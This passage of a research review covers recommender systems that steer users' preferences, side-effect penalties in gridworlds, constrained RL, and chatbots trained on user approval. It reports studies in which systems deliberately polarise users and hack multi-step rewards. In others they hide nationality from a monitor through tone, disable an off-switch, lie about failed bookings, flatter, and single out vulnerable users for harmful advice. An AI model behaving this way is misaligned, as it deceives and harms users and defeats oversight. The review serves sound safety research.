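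The failures under selection have a more obvious counterpart in industry. A company runs an outer loop when it trains several rankers to win the next click and then keeps the one with the best monthly figures. Choosing among a handful of versions is probably weak selection, though, and small populations failed less often in the tests.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners, and move every learner to the next copy after each step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the learner that arrives next, which raises a competitor's score. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before selection.

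This reduced steering to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both unit tests, and every Q-learning run passed. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping failed as a remedy in a simulated news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article always increases the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see use the service more. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 small neural networks to predict clicks, with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but readers' interests also shifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. The extra shift in interests appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, so testing weaker recommenders would not have revealed it. Context swapping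 did not noticeably reduce the shift under selection, and without selection it mainly slowed learning.

Krueger and colleagues suggest that swapping is unsuitable here because the copies start with the same readers but drift apart, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) add that each learner eventually returns to the copies it has influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. When they reran the simulation, swapping at first reduced the drift in readers' interests because the recommenders learned more slowly. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift ended up larger than without swapping.

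### User tampering

Those recommenders were trained on one prediction at a time. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a Q-learner a reward that covered a whole session of 30 recommendations. They say a recommender *exploits user tampering* if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. This definition doesn't require judging the system's intentions, but training in that other world is possible only in a simulation.

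The recommender chooses among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking each of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance. This rule simplifies findings from studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

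With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which few of them clicked, and in the second half it showed mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It recommended centrist articles to the centrist user, whose tastes it could not shift. It followed the same patterns with partisan users it had not encountered in training.

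The strategy gained little. Showing the strong-left user only left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average. If the right-wing articles raised the click rate to 75%, the last 15 recommendations would bring about 11 clicks, and the first 15 perhaps two or three more. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a crude policy, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar reward. Even so, the system learned the tampering policy every time it was retrained.

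The researchers built the world so that tampering would work, and used basic Q-learning because it provably converges towards the best policy. The experiment therefore shows that the best policy for getting clicks can include deliberate polarization. A large neural network might fail to find that policy, and real users may not react as the simulated users did.

### Penalising shifts in preferences

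One way to discourage such policies is to estimate how a recommender would change its users and penalize it for those changes. Carroll and colleagues tried this in their 2022 work on preference shifts. They trained a model on past records to estimate a user's current preferences and, from those, predict the user's next click. They then ran the model forward to estimate how preferences might develop under an undeployed recommender.

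They then score the chosen items three times: by the user's preferences at that moment, by the user's initial preferences, and by the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The random recommender serves as a rough inaction baseline. The penalised objective is the sum of the three scores, so a recommender gains less from items that appeal only to the tastes it has created. In this table, the training used the simulated users' true reactions:

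| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender pushed users towards one narrow region of tastes, and the short-sighted one did the same less strongly. The penalty kept users much closer to both comparison paths. It also cut engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which left the penalised recommender below even the short-sighted one with no penalty, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The rise in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained on that sum.

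A real company would have to rely on the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues used it to train and evaluate recommenders, it ranked them correctly but overrated the unpenalised long-horizon policy, which steered users most. The model estimated a sum of 7.17 for that policy, when the true sum was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised policy was close, at 15.15 against a true 15.52. The method also assumes a rule for how preferences lead to clicks. In addition, the simulated users were easier to satisfy in some regions of taste, so recommenders could gain by steering users there.

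### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues leave the gains from steering out of the reward instead of penalising the change. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. A path-specific objective scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would under some default behaviour, so the system gains nothing by changing that part.

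In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. If the designers would have subtracted 11 for the push, its true score is −1. The path-specific agent calculates the reward for pushing as though the person were still blocking the short way, so pushing earns nothing, and it takes the long way and scores 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It can therefore respond to changes in the delicate part of the environment, here the person's position, without having a reason to cause them.

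Farquhar and colleagues applied this to the simulated news recommender, treating readers' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate. They tried three defaults: interests frozen at the start, interests under random recommendations, and interests that drift slightly towards each reader's favourite topic. All three reduced the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and each increased training time by less than 15%.

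This loss was much smaller than the 30% loss of engagement in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, probably because steering produced fewer extra clicks here. Where steering produces many clicks, any method that stops it will greatly reduce clicks.

Much of the drift remained, however, because these readers become more interested in whatever they see. Even a random recommender changed their interests somewhat, and an accurate one changed them more by showing the same topics often. The method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues know of no way to prove stability. The calculation also depends on what would have happened along a path the system did not take. Experiments alone can't determine that beyond a single step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

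### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A short horizon limits what a system can plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to recover some of that ability by having an overseer supply the foresight. At each step, training maximises

immediate reward + overseer's approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give it without seeing what the action leads to. The system can then learn long plans, but only from steps that look sensible to the overseer. The target is *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in an unwanted way by combining several steps.

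In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests and for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but trivial tests, followed by poor code that passed them. The short-sighted version used the same rewards, but did not credit the test-writing step with reward that the code earned later. It earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

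In another experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With short-sighted training, nationality had no effect, and the decisions were about as good as they could be without it.

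The protection depends on where approval comes from. When the researchers based it on the loan decisions that a frozen copy of the model then made, the hidden signals returned, because approval based on results rewards whatever produces those results, including cheating.

The method also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't understand, and it doesn't stop a single action, such as a chatbot's flattering reply, from winning undeserved approval. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on 2025 systems, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and correct. The language-model tasks had only two steps, so the evidence on longer plans comes from a small grid world in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and push in two.

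*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up that grid world. In the original data, agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases, while those given short-sighted training with perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced perfect approval with approval learned from examples. The best such agent also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. An agent that seldom completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval would remain safe with enough training to be useful. In a news feed, learned approval would also have to predict whether an article is good for its reader in the long run, which clicks do not measure.

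## Experiments in simulated worlds: penalties for side effects and limits on harm

A path-specific objective protects only the parts of the world that its designers have marked as delicate. Someone who tells a robot to carry a box across a room may not think to mention the vase in its way, and no list could cover everything else the robot might break. Side-effect penalties are meant to make safety part of the reward without such a list. They reduce the system's reward for changing the world or closing off options, and rely on the task's own reward to outweigh the penalty for changes the task needs.

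Most tests have used gridworlds, simulated floors of a few dozen squares where a program, called the agent, moves one square at a time.

### A measure of change, a baseline and a weight

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β is the weight on the penalty. This weight lets the agent break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty, but keeps it from walking through a vase just to save a few steps.

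One simple measure is whether the agent could still return to the baseline. This treats all irreversible changes alike, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state x:

d(s; s′) = average over all x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

If the agent needs at least k steps to get from s to x, then R(s; x) is γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor. If it can't get there, R is 0.

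*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect under the i-th function after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The agent's reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

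where R is the task reward and λ the weight. Random goals can work because serious damage interferes with many goals at once. Spilled paint, for instance, hinders every goal that needs a clean factory floor. In the gridworlds, as few as five random goals were enough.

The penalty weight, λ, still has to be set correctly. Reaching the goal square earns 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty is then 1, so finishing is worth 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

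### Choosing the baseline

Two of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds have a conveyor belt. In one, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. In the other, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off.

A simplified version, with invented figures, shows how the baseline matters. The object is on the belt, off the belt or gone (eaten or broken). Taking it off, putting it back and riding to the end each take one step, and γ is 0.9. Ignoring where the agent stands, reachability is:

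| From | To on belt | To off belt | To gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| On belt | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Off belt | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Gone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the baseline is "on belt" and the object is gone, the penalty is (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3 = 0.63. If the object is off the belt, the penalty is (0.1 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06. With a weight of 10, the total penalties over 20 steps are:

| Baseline | Sushi: leave it | Sushi: take it off | Vase: take it off and keep it | Vase: take it off, then put it back |
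|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 126.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 114.6 |
| Inaction throughout | 0 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 1.0 |
| Inaction for one step | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Inaction for one step, with look-ahead | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 |

When the starting state is the baseline, a normal meal counts as damage, and the agent can avoid most of the penalty by taking the diner's sushi. More generally, this baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent or reverse changes it did not cause.

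The inaction baseline removes that problem but creates another. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase differs from the baseline and the agent is penalized at every step. The agent therefore does best to collect its 50 points, put the vase back on the belt and let it break, which leaves it with 49.0 points instead of 37.3. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

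Both failures occurred in the experiments, even with the best of eight weights for each penalty. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi. With the inaction baseline, most agents whose penalty also covered reversible changes put the vase back. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so the penalties caused the bad behaviour.

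The *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and has nothing to offset afterwards. This baseline worked in both worlds with either measure.

The penalty still depends on what counts as doing nothing. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash and any coffee in it will spill. An agent driving the car would therefore get no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. Inaction here would have to mean something like following the road, and it is hard to find one definition that works for every task.

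### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline handles delayed harm poorly. In the example, the agent loses 6.3 points for smashing the vase directly, but only 0.3 for putting it on a belt that will smash it one step later, because the vase is still intact when the agent puts it there. The agent gets no further penalty when the vase breaks, because the belt would have broken it whether or not the agent acted on that step.

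Looking ahead corrects this by comparing two imagined futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing instead of taking the action. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, putting the vase on the belt then incurs a penalty of 5.7 points, nearly as much as smashing it.

In a more extreme case, the designers will shut the agent down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 point per step. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch on the first step is worth 250 points. Doing nothing on that step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next one. The penalty is therefore based on a change of 1, although the real difference between staying on and being shut down is 250. The version of attainable utility preservation without a model of the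 future did disable the switch.

This case is also why Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses. Staying on makes the agent better able to pursue its auxiliary goals, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from staying on. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also stop the agent from making welcome improvements.

Looking ahead requires a model of how the world would develop without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator, and Turner and colleagues' planning agents looked only nine steps ahead. To penalise a feed's effect on its readers in the same way, a platform would need to predict months of their lives with and without one recommendation. The prediction would be most uncertain for the slow effects the penalty is meant to catch.

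### A larger simulated world

The exact form of relative reachability also compares every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grids. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. Its cells live or die according to their neighbours, and agents earn points for creating or removing certain cells. The side-effect score measures how much the agents disturb green patterns that the reward ignores. Instead of the large set of random goals, the method used a single auxiliary goal, produced by a neural network trained on random exploration.

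In the most chaotic task, the penalty cut side effects to 39% of an ordinary learner's, and the agent earned 11% more reward. The penalty cut side effects only to three-quarters of the ordinary learner's in another task, and to 63% in a third, where it also lowered the reward. A simple penalty for any difference from the starting state prevented more side effects in two of the three still worlds, but in the chaotic one the agent with that penalty usually earned no reward. When the researchers set the penalty weight too high, the agent stopped moving.

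### Rewarding what happens to others

These penalties protect the agent's own ability to reach states or goals. That is an indirect way to protect people, who may care about things the agent has no use for. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead reward the agent for how well others can expect to do after it has finished. When its task ends in state s, it receives an additional

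γ × α × Σ P(V) × V(s),

where each V gives the future reward that someone could expect from s, P(V) is the probability that V is the right description, and α is a *caring coefficient*. Other versions count only the worst-off person, or give no credit for leaving people better off than they were at the start.

In one experiment, two agents each have to make a box in a factory that has only one key. They work at the same time, so the first agent receives a share α of the second's reward at each step instead of a sum at the end.

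| Caring coefficient α | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent ignores the second, it leaves with the key. By returning the key, it loses 1 point and saves the second agent 90, so a coefficient slightly above 1/90 is enough to make it do so. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent lets the second go first, which transfers 8 points to the second without raising the total. In a version where the agents took turns, very high coefficients led the first agent to give up more points than it saved the second.

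Making an agent care about one person can also hurt another. In a separate illustration, a garden's owner loses 20 points when someone walks through it. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

The method needs a realistic distribution over what other people want and can achieve, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not try to obtain. They suggest that it might come from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and warn that an agent with the wrong distribution could do harm while appearing considerate. People's rewards may also be on different scales. If others' expected rewards are negative, the agent may gain by never finishing its task. The other agents' goals are fixed in these experiments, but if the agent dealt with people whose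 preferences can change, the same reward would give it a reason to make them easier to please, as in Bob's case.

### Limits on average harm and on every run

Designers who can specify a harm, but don't know how large a penalty to give it, can set a limit on it instead. A *constrained* Markov decision process gives each step a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected total cost at or below a threshold d. Many methods enforce the threshold with a learned multiplier, as in the lending simulations.

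*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) compared seven such methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three difficulty levels. The robots incurred costs for speeding, entering hazardous areas or, in one task, putting down a leg they should have kept raised. After 500 million training steps, a policy counted as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25. No method was best on every task, and learning safe policies from camera images remained largely unsolved, even though the simulator measured every harm exactly.

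Designers often lack such a measure. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes *SafeQIL*, a method that tries to infer the limits from expert demonstrations. On a difficult driving task, SafeQIL reduced the cost by 76%, to 70.11 ± 72.96. The average was still nearly three times the usual limit of 25, and the spread was larger than the average.

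A limit on average cost can still allow very high costs in individual runs. Suppose a policy has no cost in 99 runs out of 100 and a cost of 2,000 in the other (invented figures). Its average cost is 20, which meets a limit of 25. It also meets a *chance constraint* that allows 1% of runs to exceed 25, but it fails an *almost-sure constraint*, which requires the probability of exceeding the limit to be zero. If each run is one user of a feed, the average limit allows all the harm to fall on one user in a hundred.

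Limits that apply to every run are harder to check than limits on the average. If 128 test runs produce no violation, the true violation rate could still plausibly be as high as 2.3%. Per-run limits can also conflict with average limits during training. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the overall budget with a survival constraint that applies at each step. This greatly reduced constraint violations in a standard set of robot tasks, but on one driving task a version with a fixed weight either exceeded the average limit or lost most of its reward.

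### Tests outside gridworlds and games

Researchers have rarely tested side-effect penalties in realistic settings. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) observe in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that research on language-model agents has mostly measured side effects without training the agents to avoid them.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects in 201 simulated office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It judged changes by whether the user had authorised them, rather than by comparison with what would have happened without the agent. Across 11 language models, 15.2% of runs made an unauthorised change, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. Among runs that completed the task, the share was 12.8%. Many of these cases came from ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counted any change made before asking the user as a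 violation. On clear requests, the share among successful runs was 4.1%.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trained a small language model to complete tasks by typing commands on a real computer system, with a penalty for destructive commands such as deleting a database. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive commands rose from about 4 to 13. Task success was about 10% with the penalty and 12% without it. That difference is within the noise, so the test is little help in predicting how much the penalty would reduce a more capable agent's success. In a separate test with no reward for finishing the task, the penalty drove success to zero in every run, because doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid violations. The designers also had to list the forbidden actions in advance, which relative reachability and attainable utility preservation were meant to make unnecessary.

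Two other studies applied penalties without retraining the model. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to choose among a system's proposed actions, and kept violations close to a chosen rate in coding tasks and text games. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, told coding agents that they would lose points for breaking absent teams' software. This cut the share of favours between agents that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%, but also made the agents help less often.

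## Experiments with chatbots rewarded for user approval

Chatbots get part of their reward from what people think of their replies. In the usual method, people compare pairs of replies, developers train a *reward model* to predict which reply people prefer, and the chatbot learns to write replies that score highly. Companies can also train on free data from their own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. As with the final-reward objective, the rating comes after the reply has affected the person, so a chatbot can earn approval by helping people or by changing how they judge the help. One likely result is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with and flatter users more than is warranted. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that Meta found predictions of user approval unsuitable as a direct reward.

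### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from users played by another language model. The simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, collected new conversations and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. They used four settings:

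| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user wants to continue a harmful habit | Encouragement | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, out of the user's sight | Not hearing about an error | To claim the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The good experience that follows if they try it | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
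| Politics: the user asks a question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wanted to hear that she could take medicine from work and sell it. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to hide it. The original model had been through safety training and rarely did anything like this, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few training rounds. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, learned similar behaviour.

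This behaviour did not require a long horizon. Therapy and political conversations lasted a single turn, so the chatbot gained nothing from any later effect on users. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour *feedback gaming* because it exploits a flaw in how people give ratings, and reserve *tampering* for deeper and more lasting changes to the people themselves. The advice setting came closest to the steering studied in earlier sections, since the chatbot influenced users' later ratings by changing what they did. Training with horizons of up to ten steps did not produce significantly more harm, but training was unstable at that length. The result is therefore weak evidence against the theoretical prediction that longer horizons make influence more worthwhile.

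### Singling out vulnerable users

Few people would approve of a therapist encouraging them to drink, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which most users rewarded sound advice and a minority rewarded encouragement. The chatbot received a short profile of each user that described vulnerable users as easily convinced or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

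Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The two groups approve of opposite replies, so the chatbot gets more approval by telling them apart than by treating everyone alike.

The chatbot learned to target vulnerable users even faster when profiles did not mention gullibility and differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. When profiles and opening messages were identical, the chatbot could identify vulnerable users only from the rest of the conversation. In that setup, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

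Tests that average over all users can miss this. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

### Safety examples and a judge

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training, where they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy worked.

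They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried several versions of the judge, including one with a written list of principles and one that turned the removed conversations into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, though no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from making them, a tactic the judge was worse at recognising. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

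When the researchers let the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. During training, they had rewarded only its replies, not its reasoning.

### Evolving penalties

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the list of forbidden tricks grows during training, whereas a fixed judge has to recognise each new trick without help. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters as a counsellor. Its reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists, so the chatbot was rewarded for the approval of experts rather than patients. To measure quality separately from the reward, the researchers had the chatbot counsel simulated patients for ten turns and had another model grade the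 conversations from 1 to 6.

With the reward model alone, the reward score rose throughout training, while measured quality peaked and then fell. The chatbot picked up habits that the reward model scored highly. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and replies became longer and more formulaic. In a parallel experiment on short stories, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

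The proposed method, Dynalize, adds a second language model that reads 32 recent replies every five training steps, looking for bad habits among the replies that scored above average. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A judge model then checks every reply against the list, and the reward becomes

reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties the reply triggers.

The method removes a penalty from the list once replies stop triggering it. Over 200 steps, the method found 20 habits in the counselling task, such as asking several questions at once and lecturing patients on why a technique works.

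| Training | Reward-model score, late in training | Quality at its peak | Quality late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| With evolving penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |

The penalties raised quality and removed most of the decline, but slightly lowered the reward score. About half of the final difference in quality comes from one of the five grading criteria, natural and unrepetitive language. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the conversations, but two other graders found differences at least as large.

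Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 examples that taught it to reject the known bad habits. They then trained a new counsellor on it. The reward score again rose while quality fell, and most of the new counsellor's bad habits were different from the earlier ones.

The method can only penalise what appears in its samples. Each check covers 16 prompts, and a habit must appear under at least two of them. If 2% of prompts came from vulnerable users, a check would include at least two such prompts only about 4% of the time. This would probably happen at least once over the 40 checks in a run, but the model proposing penalties would still have to recognise the pattern. Dynalize has so far dealt mainly with irritating habits of style, and its success there is limited evidence of how it would handle targeted manipulation.

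### What flattering replies do to people

Experiments with simulated users can't show whether real people reward flattery, or whether it changes them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. When asked for personal advice, the models did so 49% more often than people did. Reddit users had judged the writers of 2,000 posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writers 51% of the time.

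The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, counting only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the act. The large majority of replies did neither. Counting every reply, the typical model endorsed roughly a tenth of the statements.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Some participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed for a conflict, and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how participants who got sycophantic replies differed from those who got critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

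| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, some told that a person wrote the reply | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor being told that it came from an AI made a significant difference to these judgements.

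Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated these replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and rated their own likelihood of returning for similar advice about 13% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and often described it as objective or honest.

These experiments compare endorsement with criticism and have no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people reconsider, rather than from flattery making them more stubborn. The experiments also measured people's intentions, straight after one conversation.

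### Three weeks of affirmation

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, with 3,075 participants in total, on how sycophancy affects people's relationships with friends and family. For comparison, the researchers used a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a second step removed any leftover validation from its replies.

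In the longest study, 1,364 people either used no chatbot or had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The table compares the sycophantic and neutral chatbots in that study and in two single-conversation studies. The effect size *d* is the difference between group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

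| Outcome | When measured | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support from the chatbot | After one conversation | 0.54 |
| Recognition of one's strengths by the chatbot | After one conversation | 0.73 |
| Practical advice and new perspectives | After one conversation | 0.07, not significant |
| Effort expected to be understood by a friend, relative or partner | After one conversation | 0.18 |
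| Sense of having talked about the problem enough | After one conversation | 0.26 |
| Inclination to ask the chatbot rather than close people | Over three weeks | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Over three weeks | −0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | Over three weeks | −0.03, not significant |
| Intellectual humility | After three weeks | 0.01, not significant |

The effects on relationships are small. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social life at 5.51 on average on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 for users of the neutral one. With a *d* of 0.2, a random user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a random user of the neutral one about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that small shifts could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. However, they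 chose conversation topics in which users were considering or had done something questionable, so effects in ordinary use may be smaller.

The sycophantic chatbot did not make people more certain of their views than the neutral one did. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that criticism produced much of the large differences Cheng and colleagues found. But if people read neutral replies as mild approval, a comparison with those replies understates the effect of flattery.

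In the last of the five studies, 500 people briefly tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

Making a chatbot more sycophantic does not always increase user approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people use one of four versions of a chatbot to discuss policy or improve emails. When simulated users repeatedly challenged the chatbot on factual questions, a version told to put accuracy before agreement answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying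 than the others. They rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the default, which was already fairly sycophantic.

The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails. But each study had about 50 people per version, probably too few to detect effects as small as those in the three-week trial.

### Approval that moves with the system's influence

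In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the replies that made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise also received higher ratings. Training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for that influence, even if nobody intended it.

Training on people's ratings can make a chatbot more sycophantic. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on ratings collected from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Two years later, 530 of those people talked to several versions of the model without knowing which was which. They preferred the versions trained on the ratings to the original, but those versions were also more sycophantic and wordier, and did more to form a relationship with the user. It is less certain how much of the sycophancy in commercial chatbots comes from this kind of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026)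 calls the evidence mixed, partly because many tests count how often a model changes its answer under pressure, which also depends on how confident the model was in its original answer.

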